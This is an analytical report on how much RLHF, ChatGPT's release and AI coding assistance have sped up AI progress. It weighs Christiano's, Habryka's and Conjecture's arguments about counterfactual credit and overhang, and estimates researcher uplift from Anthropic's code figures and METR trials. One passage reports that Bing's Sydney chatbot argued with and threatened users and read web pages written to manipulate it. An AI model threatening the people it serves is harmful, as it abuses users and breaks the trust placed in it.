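
These weeks are the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF's share of them depends on what OpenAI could have made without it. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and made it easy for anyone to try. Habryka expected supervised training to be much more laborious and to give less control over the model, especially over controversial statements, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

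OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much RLHF helped. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, and noticed on the day ChatGPT was released that it was much better at dialogue. But text-davinci-003 may also have had better training data, and ChatGPT seemed to remember more of a conversation, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

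Schulman's later account supports part of each position. He told Patel that someone outside OpenAI with access to GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, could have made something "decently close" without reinforcement learning. But he said one round of training on human-written examples would not have been enough. People would have had to edit the model's own answers and retrain it several times, which "looks a bit more like RL" and would have been "non-trivial". He also thought the switch to conversation itself helped. Raters had an intuitive sense of how a helpful assistant should behave in a chat, whereas completing a text helpfully was a poorly defined task that confused raters and was harder for the model to learn.

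A natural experiment of sorts followed in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, argued with some users and threatened them. In the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post about this behaviour, the writer Gwern suggested that Microsoft had hurriedly trained an early GPT-4 on sample dialogues and skipped RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was a version of GPT-4. Microsoft's public description of the training mentioned nothing like RLHF, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had made the difference between a product that could succeed and one that couldn't.

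That conclusion is too strong. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model and training data, and it read live web pages, some of which users had written to manipulate it. One commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although neither had gone through RLHF. Microsoft may therefore have done the supervised training badly. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he remained sceptical and suggested a bet that more supervised training would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's. Sydney is good evidence that a rushed chatbot without RLHF could fail in public, but much weaker evidence that a carefully trained one would.

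RLHF and related methods became more valuable over time, as Christiano had expected in his essay. In 2024 Patel put the current GPT-4 about 100 Elo points above the original, so people would prefer its answers about 64% of the time (own arithmetic). Schulman attributed most of this gain to post-training, which includes RLHF but also better data and repeated rounds of collecting it. Christiano also concluded that the more useful RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it.

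### Whether others would have built it soon

If others would have developed a technique a year later, its developers deserve credit for one year of its effects. A 1% speed-up from RLHF would have shortened timelines by 3.7 days if others had needed one more year to develop it, and by 11 days if they had needed three (own arithmetic). One commenter argued that if people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it must have been neutral overall. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that getting things done sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

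Habryka saw little sign that anyone else was close. He pointed to the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which he put at a year and a half, though it was closer to two and a half. He also wrote that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which had presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human judgements, two months before ChatGPT. But Sparrow isn't fully independent evidence by his standard either, because Irving, who worked on it, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. Google had also built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman described them as made more for entertainment than for practical tasks.

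Christiano expected that Schulman's team would have built ChatGPT, or something equally good, without his own earlier work. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. What Schulman said in the later interview fits Christiano's account of how the work developed. He said that GPT-3 had changed his team's direction, and that an earlier project on answering questions with a web browser had shown the need for conversation. Nobody had made Habryka's argument to Schulman, so the interview can't show how he would have responded to it.

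The alternative to ChatGPT's release is easier to date. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would otherwise have caused the same wave of attention, ChatGPT brought it forward by 15 weeks. Christiano's one to four weeks would then mean that 7% to 27% of this head start lasts until AGI, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would mean that between half and all of it does (own arithmetic). The assumption is debatable because work on ChatGPT also improved GPT-4. Schulman said that early versions of GPT-4 gave some amazing answers but were too unreliable to release, and that his team later combined the chat data with the instruction-following data.

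The same 15 weeks show why Christiano objected to counting the whole $10 billion. If investors were going to spend an extra $10 billion a year anyway and ChatGPT only made them start 15 weeks earlier, it added about $2.8 billion in total. That is 0.6% to 1.4% of Habryka's one-year total, and would bring AI progress forward by 2 to 5 days even if progress rises one for one with investment (own arithmetic).

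### When the causes add up to too much

Christiano also objected to the $10 billion by pointing to other events that had affected AI investment, including the founding of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, the unexpected effectiveness of transformers (the architecture behind modern language models), and Google's decision not to scale up its own models aggressively. If each got credit on the same scale as ChatGPT, he argued, together they would explain far more than the actual variation in investment.

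The problem comes from adding up counterfactual effects. ChatGPT needed both a capable language model and some way to train it for conversation, so removing either one removes the whole $10 billion. Each therefore has a counterfactual effect of $10 billion, but together they didn't produce $20 billion. To divide the credit, one has to give each cause a share so that the shares add up to the total.

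Christiano himself pointed out, in Habryka's defence, that variation follows a different rule. The variances of independent causes add up, and a variance is the square of a typical deviation. A hundred independent events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion therefore produce a typical deviation of $100 billion (100 × 10² = 100²), rather than the $1,000 billion you would get by adding the deviations. So an effect of $10 billion isn't absurd for one event among many. If products cause a typical deviation of $50–125 billion, an event worth $10 billion explains between 0.6% and 4% of their variance rather than 8% to 20% (own arithmetic). Habryka accepted the correction and said he had been "thinking of the math a bit wrong".

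Double counting can also happen inside a single estimate. If Google responds to ChatGPT by spending more on AI, that money can count as extra investment or as an effect of racing, but not both. The racing part of Habryka's estimate should therefore include only effects that don't come from the extra investment, such as companies releasing models earlier.

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which on his figures means at least 4 to 8 weeks. That is around ten times Christiano's estimate of a few days (own arithmetic). But Christiano was estimating one person's effect, while Habryka was estimating the effect of a technique that several teams developed, so their figures would differ somewhat even if they agreed about everything else.

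### What later investment shows

Investment has since grown so much that $10 billion looks small. By Epoch AI's count, capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle came close to $500 billion in 2025, and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give $380 billion in 2025 for the five largest American technology firms, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Epoch AI also counts new finance leases, which may explain part of the difference.

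Industry analysts often date the boom to ChatGPT. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that spending on giant data centres had ballooned since its launch, when "AI fever took hold". Chip supply fits this timing, since Epoch AI finds a surge in new AI computing power in 2023 and slower growth afterwards. But comparing spending before and after November 2022 also attributes to ChatGPT the effects of GPT-4 and every later model.

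Data on individual companies point to a slower response. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, 2024) compared what American executives said about AI with what their companies spent. The economists counted more than five times as many sentences about AI on earnings calls after ChatGPT's release as before, but they found no similar rise in spending on capital and research.

*Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) covers a longer period and classifies public companies by how positively they spoke about AI. In 2023, investment grew more slowly at the AI-positive companies than at other companies. In the first three quarters of 2025 it grew about 25 percentage points faster, and since early 2024 the AI-positive companies have accounted for all the growth in capital spending by American public companies. Most of that growth came from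 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. On earnings calls, the largest companies attributed their spending to demand from cloud customers.

This delay partly supports Christiano's view that much of the investment would have come anyway. By early 2024 GPT-4 had been available for most of a year, so even without ChatGPT, companies could have learned what language models could do. But data centres take time to plan and build, so some decisions behind 2024's spending probably date from the months just after ChatGPT's release. The companies that invested most in AI also had reason to speak well of it, so the figures don't show that optimism caused the investment.

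*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, comes closer to a test of cause and effect. It treats ChatGPT's release as an outside shock and compares one group of companies with others in the same industries before and after it. The first group talked more about AI afterwards but reduced its substantive investment relative to the others. This suggests that publicity about AI doesn't always bring in money. But the method can only detect differences between the groups, so it would miss any increase that ChatGPT caused in both, and the study provides little evidence about the few American companies that account for most of the spending.

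We can't tell from these figures how many weeks ChatGPT saved, because total spending would look much the same whether it saved few or many. At 70% a year, spending grows by about 1% a week. If the whole boom had started one week later, the five companies would have spent about $5 billion less in 2025, and if it had started 15 weeks later, about $70 billion less. In both cases the growth rate would still have been 70%. An estimate in dollars also needs a date, because spending grows so fast. Habryka's $10 billion was 2% to 5% of his total for 2023, but only about 2% of what the five companies spent in 2025. Their ordinary growth added that much in two weeks (own arithmetic).

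## Whether an early gain grows or shrinks

Under the conversion rules, a gain either keeps its size until the milestone or shrinks as outside resources grow. Some people expect it to grow instead. Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued this in February 2023 in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. The post, partly a response to Christiano's essay on RLHF, disputed the idea that advancing AI does little harm if others would soon have done the same work.

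### The compounding argument

Conjecture wrote that progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exhausted the current approach. Moving the curve up "even a little, early on" could therefore have large consequences. In the post's graph, a curve that started slightly above another reached the line marking the first lethal AGI much sooner. Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would quickly add up.

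Shah replied in the comments on the post that the push in the graph wasn't small, since it equaled the progress everyone else combined would make in a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe. He thought an effect of that size would take something like a training method that reached GPT-3's performance with the computing power of its predecessor, GPT-2. He also argued that if capability grows exponentially, compounding doesn't add to the timeline shift, which is still the time others would have needed to make the same progress.

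Conjecture answered that it had drawn the graph only to illustrate compounding, and gave an example in money. If a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion now and this money compounds at 20% a year, the total ten years later will be higher by far more than $2 billion. That is correct, since the extra money grows to $12.4 billion, but the rest of the investment grows at the same rate. If the field started with $100 billion, the discovery puts it 2% ahead both at the start and ten years later, which is a lead of 40 days of growth each time (own arithmetic).

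Conjecture added that making the same discovery later would leave less money at the end of the ten years. Shah asked why the discovery should be worth the same now as later. If a discovery is worth 2% of investment whenever it comes, making it in the tenth year also adds $12.4 billion.

Conjecture made a stronger point when it wrote that people at the bottom of the curve can't easily tell how large their effect is. Someone who thinks a method is worth a week of progress might be wrong by a factor of ten. But if the method moves the arrival date by ten weeks, that is because it was worth ten weeks from the start.

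The warning about many small accelerations is also correct, but it is about how they add up, not whether each one grows. Christiano guessed in the same thread that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of AI researchers, and that they advance capabilities about a tenth as much as they would if they were trying to. Together they would account for 0.1% to 1% of the research that advances capabilities (own calculation).

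### Faster-than-exponential growth

One commenter agreed that the exponential model did not support the claim but thought that a hyperbolic model might. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Some forecasters take such curves seriously. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) argues that AGI could complete tasks of any length, so if anyone builds it, the long-term trend in the time horizon must be faster than exponential.

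Suppose capability C follows dC/dt = kC². From a starting level C₀, it becomes infinite after time T = 1/(kC₀). A sudden 1% jump in capability cuts the remaining time to T/1.01, which saves 36 days if ten years were left. This again equals the time the field would have needed to gain 1% without the jump, since capability is growing by 10% a year at that point (own arithmetic).

When the higher curve becomes infinite, the lower one is still finite, but it is only 36 days behind. The same percentage jump saves more time if it comes early. With one year left, a 1% jump saves 3.6 days instead of 36, because the field now needs only 3.6 days to gain 1%. Early contributions therefore matter more if they are measured in percent of capability, but not if they are measured by the time others would have needed to make them.

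If progress follows an S-curve that flattens before AGI, its pace may no longer depend only on the level reached, and Shah's rule may then fail. If researchers switch to a new approach once the old one stops producing improvements, an early gain lets them switch sooner and they keep their lead. But if the new approach has to wait for a new generation of chips, the lead disappears while they wait.

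### What would make a gain grow

The effect of a push grows if it makes the field faster at every later level of capability. Suppose a method puts the field a month ahead and also persuades investors to permanently increase spending, which makes progress 1% faster. With ten years left, the method saves about 66 days, of which 36 come from the lasting speed-up. If research capacity also doubles every year for unrelated reasons, the month's lead shrinks to less than an hour and the lasting speed-up saves 5 days (own arithmetic).

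For an early gain to grow, investors have to spend more at each level of capability than they otherwise would have. If they respond only to what AI can do, a field that is a month ahead gets its investment a month earlier, but the original month already includes that effect. A release that starts a race between companies could raise spending in this way, which is why the racing scenarios mattered so much in Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT.

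Speeding up progress can also change which approach the field pursues. Conjecture argued that Christiano treated the current approach, large general-purpose language models that improve with scale, as inevitable. It claimed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 led the field to this approach by drawing attention to scaling, and that without them the field might have favoured symbolic methods or systems that split problems among smaller neural networks. If so, asking how soon others would have taken the same step gives the wrong answer, because they might have pursued a different approach.

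This argument is reasonable for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it doesn't extend easily to RLHF or ChatGPT. Conjecture itself says the direction was set by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. And even if the direction was contingent, we can't infer from that how many years the other path would have taken.

### Why a gain might shrink

Christiano expected an early gain to shrink. He called it "a really strong bet" that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, and said the open questions were how large the effect is and how valuable time is at different stages. He estimated that because investment, computing power and training people take calendar time, making AI look a year more advanced brings arrival forward by only half a year, which implies a pass-through of one half.

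He also gave the example of GPT-3. If someone had built it in 2010, he thought, the field might have reached the level of early 2023 in 2018. Further scaling would have been slower because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and training runs would already have been larger. By this report's calculation, GPT-3 would have come ten years early and the systems of 2023 five years early, so half of the lead would have remained.

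A pass-through of one half means that the part of research capacity that grows for outside reasons roughly doubles between the gain and the milestone's arrival. The longer the wait, the slower the yearly growth this requires, and over ten years it is only 7% a year (own arithmetic). Christiano's estimate of one half is therefore high for a distant milestone if most of the growth in chips and money would happen anyway, but low if most of it follows from better AI.

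A one-off gain in algorithms fades for a similar reason in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. New ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so a field that makes an advance early faces the harder problems sooner, without any extra computing power for experiments.

Limits on spending could remove the gain altogether. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. If timelines are long, investment reaches its maximum before AI begins to improve explosively, whether or not companies start spending early. Early spending then just slows later growth in spending, and the explosive phase starts on the same date, provided the early spending doesn't also speed up hardware and software research. If timelines are short, investment hasn't reached its maximum by then,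 so early spending brings the date forward. Several of the model's parameters are arbitrary, and a commenter objected that the maximum keeps rising as the world spends more on AI chips.

### Overhang

Christiano also expected gains to shrink because of overhang, the room for fast progress that builds up while people fail to make an easy improvement. If nobody had developed RLHF, language models would still have grown larger, and people would have underestimated them for longer. Once someone tried RLHF, a much better model would have improved all at once. After that, having had RLHF earlier would help only through what people had already learned, built or invested because of it.

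The type of improvement therefore matters. Christiano thought that not coming up with RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting would be a particularly ineffective way to slow progress, because both ideas are fairly obvious and quick to implement. Researchers might even skip them and go straight to more sophisticated versions. A chip factory takes years to build, so a delay in building one is harder to make up.

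Conjecture objected that removing an overhang can't be clearly distinguished from discovering a new capability, since both make AI more capable sooner. Shah replied that this was Christiano's point, namely that discovering a capability has the benefit of removing an overhang. Neither observation shows how much of the gain lasts.

Another commenter in the thread described two extremes. At one, an overhang is the only thing keeping the world from AGI, so removing it a year earlier brings AGI a year earlier. At the other, someone presses a button that instantly does half of the remaining research, and everyone then stops work until the date when that half would have been finished anyway, so AGI arrives no earlier. For a gain to disappear like this in practice, the early advance must not attract investment or give researchers new ideas. The commenter thought it was hard to be confident that these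 conditions would hold, and concluded that it was usually prudent to leave overhangs alone.

### The dispute over chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group of people around *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew about the technique a few years before it spread. Laboratories then began training models to reason this way. Conjecture concluded that the slow spread had "drastically slowed down progress".

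Christiano doubted both the history and the conclusion. He thought the technique became popular when models became smart enough to benefit from it, around the time of PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model. People at the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and it was obvious to try it on mathematics problems. He thought any delay had almost no effect on timelines, and that whatever effect there was came from investment. He also asked what large gain in capability the training had produced, since he didn't think ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming model Codex used it.

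Conjecture cited several accounts that traced the idea to *AI Dungeon*, including one by Gwern, and gave PaLM as an example of a model trained with it. It also said the technique attracted investment by making models more impressive. But it didn't estimate how much sooner any of this would have happened if the idea had spread faster.

Later events support each side on a different point. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, learn to work through long chains of thought, so the technique proved far more important than Christiano's question suggested. But the technique had been public for more than two years by then. Laboratories also needed capable models and a way to train them to reason well, and knowing about the prompt a few years earlier would have provided neither.

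In a 2025 paper, METR considered whether a related advance, training models to act as agents, was a one-time boost that would end once researchers had made the easy improvements. METR thought a lasting increase in the growth rate was more likely. The doubling time of the time horizon has since fallen from seven months to about four, which fits that view, although other improvements may have contributed.

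### The record of other technologies

The AI Impacts researcher in the thread guessed that Christiano was right, although his group's data was evidence against that view. The group had compared two simple models of progress. In one, an underlying trend depends only on time, and each new product falls somewhat above or below it. An unusually good product is then little help in predicting the distant future, and an early gain disappears. In the other model, advances come at random times and in random sizes, and each builds on the last. A large advance then makes every later level arrive sooner, and the whole gain lasts.

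The group found that progress continued at the same percentage rate after a large advance, which favours the second model. However, the researcher wrote that they "did not find evidence" that the size of an advance was *independent* of the time since the last one. His conclusion makes sense only if he meant *dependent*, and even then, failing to find evidence of dependence would not show that the two are independent.

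The effect Christiano expected would be hard to see in such data. If a field with ten years to go gains a year and later loses half of it, nine years' worth of progress takes nine and a half years, which is only about 5% slower (own arithmetic). The dataset was also small, and the analysis lacked rigorous statistics. The researcher noted that most of the trends were exponential, so a technology near the top of an S-curve might behave differently. The group also left out the model he found most realistic, in which researchers draw advances from a limited supply.

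AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for overhang more directly, by examining several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its inputs kept improving, and progress then accelerated to catch up. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, engines kept improving, and in 1963 jet-powered cars began a two-year burst of records. Even then, the record didn't quite return to its old trend.

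Optical cables caught up fully after a pause, but the pause occurred because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a commenter proposed the American navy as an example. After the Washington Naval Conference limited warships, aircraft kept improving, and the United States built aircraft carriers extremely fast in the Second World War. The post's author found no tonnage data accurate to within even a factor of two. Naval growth also depends mainly on the international situation, and the country was at war. More usefully, the commenter pointed out that faster progress after a pause doesn't have to make up all the lost time.

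This search is weaker evidence against Christiano than it first appears. AI Impacts suggested that overhang is rare because governments seldom lift bans completely and investors and skilled people leave a field while a ban lasts. Neither reason applies when a growing field overlooks a good way to prompt a model.

### Pauses and limits on computing power

A pause is the reverse of an early gain, so if the field later makes up most of the time lost to a pause, most of an early gain should also disappear. Suppose a laboratory in Gan's scenario stops capability research for a year at the start of the 18-month path from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Its research capacity doubles during that year, so if it resumes with its usual share of computing power, it covers the path in about 11 months. It finishes about 5 months late rather than 12 (own arithmetic). The pass-through is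 44%, close to Christiano's half, although Gan's numbers are illustrative.

The recovery depends entirely on chips continuing to arrive during the pause. When Gan fits his model to a proposed safety regime, he instead assumes that computing power does not grow during the year, and the laboratory finishes the full 12 months late. AI Impacts doubted that inputs would keep improving at the same rate, because AI is one of the main markets for the chips it uses.

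Ideas might also accumulate while computing power is limited. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated what share of known innovations researchers could still have discovered under various caps on computing power, and concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, concluded that limits on computing power may slow algorithmic progress substantially if most efficiency gains come from methods that work best at large scale.

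Both could be right, because discovering a method may take much less computing power than benefiting from it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes experiments in which some methods made small models worse but did better as the models grew. Finding such a method early gains little until the hardware needed to benefit from it is available, so most of the early gain would disappear. A method that helps at every scale is useful immediately, and how much of that gain lasts depends on how soon others would have found it.

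Estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to determine how much of a delay would remain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Training compute normally grows fivefold a year. If a cap froze it for a year while algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, the field would still make 5 to 9 months' worth of its usual progress, so the cap would delay it by 3 to 7 months (own arithmetic). If companies kept buying chips during that year, they could recover some of those months once the cap ended. The delay would be longer if a lack of computing power slowed algorithmic progress.

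## From faster coding to faster AI progress

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), citing Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator, reports that the share was above 90% by September. People still choose what to build, check the result and interpret experiments, and the experiments still need chips, so the fact that people write less than a tenth of the code does not mean that research runs more than ten times as fast.

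Coding uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise output per hour of coding. Researcher uplift is the factor by which they raise a researcher's total output, and the research speed-up is the factor by which they speed up a laboratory's AI progress. Each factor is normally smaller than the one before it.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa's July 2026 note starts from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and that researchers used to spend half their time coding. The figure of one half was about the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumed, pessimistically, that AI didn't help with anything else.

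Economists combine inputs like these with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common one, the Cobb–Douglas function, raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and other work stays constant, research output grows by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. At this value of β, each doubling of code raises research output by about 41%, and an eightfold increase is three doublings.

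The result depends heavily on β. Researcher uplift would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70% (my arithmetic). Kwa was very unsure of this share and wrote that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

An uplift of 2.83 means AI helps as much as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything. Hiring 2.83 times as many researchers would help less, because some work has to be done in sequence and can't be split among more people.

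### Why substitution hardly matters

The Cobb–Douglas function assumes a particular answer to how well extra code can replace other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Its parameter σ is low when the two kinds of work are useful only together and high when one can easily replace the other. Cobb–Douglas is the case σ = 1. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, then

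U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where U is researcher uplift and g is coding uplift. Anthropic published M but not g. For each value of σ, only one coding uplift is consistent with an eightfold increase in code, and it determines U.

| σ | Coding uplift needed | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
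| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have all the code they need and spend the time they save on other research. To write eight times as much code in a third of the time they used to spend on it, they must then code more than 23 times as fast. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller coding uplift is enough to produce eight times as much code. Researcher uplift is almost the same in both cases.

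This robustness is partly luck, because Anthropic's figure for M is close to 7.4. The first-order effect of σ on the estimate is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero at about that value. If code output had risen 30-fold, the estimate would be nearly 30 times as sensitive to σ (own arithmetic).

Kwa also considered a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding. If low-stakes coding becomes 22.6 times as fast, high-stakes coding becomes only 2.8 times as fast, the cube root of 22.6. Researcher uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 for the mixes of code he found plausible.

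### What a line of code is worth

Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain (HotHardware, *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor, Anthropic Wants To Hit Pause*, 2026). Kwa considered three reasons the true uplift might be below 2.

AI may write more lines of code than people do for the same task. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa called the central estimate "sketchy". Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers researcher uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. But Kwa doubted that wordier code explained much of the later growth. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter,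 and later to 8 times.

Researchers may also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include making a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. The CES formula already allows for the falling value of additional code, so these programs lower the estimate only if people write more of them than the formula predicts. That could happen if researchers use their time poorly, for instance because coding with AI is fun, but all of Kwa's formulas assume that they don't.

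Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible for a single researcher but thought Kwa was inferring too much from one metric. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The square root of that is 1.6 (own arithmetic). He also doubted that the count of contributors covered the right people.

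Kwa's own central estimate was about 2.5. The basic estimate of 2.83 leaves out any speed-up in work other than coding. If researchers also did that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.22. But Rush's corrections are modest and no published measurement rules them out, so 2.83 is better treated as the result for full-value code than as a midpoint.

### Computing power as a limit

A researcher who works almost three times as fast can think of and program more experiments, but the laboratory has no more chips to run them on. To allow for this, Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

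pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of about 3.5. Growth in computing power also speeds up research, but that part of the speed-up isn't due to AI's help.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which researchers don't speed up by working faster. Research that runs 1.77 times as fast therefore makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress would take a researcher uplift of about 5.3.

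Greenblatt considers exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies them to Kwa's uplift of 2.83. Figures not already given are this report's own arithmetic.

| Labour exponent | Pace of research | Pace of overall progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40, ten times the gain its staff reported. Greenblatt was very sceptical and expected an uplift of 40 to do far more than double the pace. Under his split between algorithms and training runs, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of 0.25, just below the range he considers plausible (own arithmetic). He says the AI Futures Project's model requires an uplift of about 8 to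 double progress.

The disagreement may be about the formula as well as the exponent. Under Cobb–Douglas, enough labour can make research arbitrarily fast on the same chips. If labour and computing power are poor substitutes, there is a ceiling. With σ = 0.5 and the same weights, the formula becomes

pace of research = 1 / (0.55/U + 0.45)

With this formula, an uplift of 2.83 gives 1.55 instead of 1.77, a small difference. An uplift of 12 gives 2.0 instead of 3.9, and the result never exceeds 2.2, however large the uplift (own arithmetic). Both formulas can therefore fit present-day data fairly well while giving very different predictions for fully automated research.

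In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue against a low ceiling on how much automating AI research could speed up progress. They consider a company with the same total computing power as today's laboratories but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

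The inference is weaker than it looks. Under the formula with a ceiling, researchers working a tenth as fast would cut the pace of research to about a sixth, but researchers working ten times as fast would only double it (own arithmetic). So one can believe that slowing researchers down would be disastrous and still expect a shortage of chips to limit the gains from speeding them up.

A fixed ceiling also has problems. By one rough estimate, computing power for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after 2012, while labour grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A formula with a low ceiling would imply that nearly all the extra chips were useless for lack of people. Better engineering can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. These are reasons to prefer something close to Cobb–Douglas for moderate changes (less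 than 30-fold), the range for which Greenblatt proposes it.

### Trials of developers

Kwa inferred a gain from a count of code, but METR measured the effect of AI on coding time directly in a randomized trial. For its first trial, METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Using data from February to June 2025, it found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that tasks would take 38% to 39% less time, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster.

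In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which had started in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results an unreliable measure of the true effect. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users didn't take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 hours. Developers who ran several AI agents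 at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

These problems probably make the second trial's estimates too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, using values deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. The adjustment raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20%, which is still well below what staff at AI companies report. But reweighting the data cannot recover people and tasks that never entered the trial, and the trial began before the models to which Anthropic's staff attribute their largest gains were available.

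### What people report

METR (2026) asked a wide range of engineers and researchers how AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025, in retrospect, and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. Only 3% of respondents gave answers anomalous enough to remove, but the remaining answers could still be wrong, since the estimate of 1.3 is for a time when AI was slowing down developers in the first trial. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they remembered that trial.

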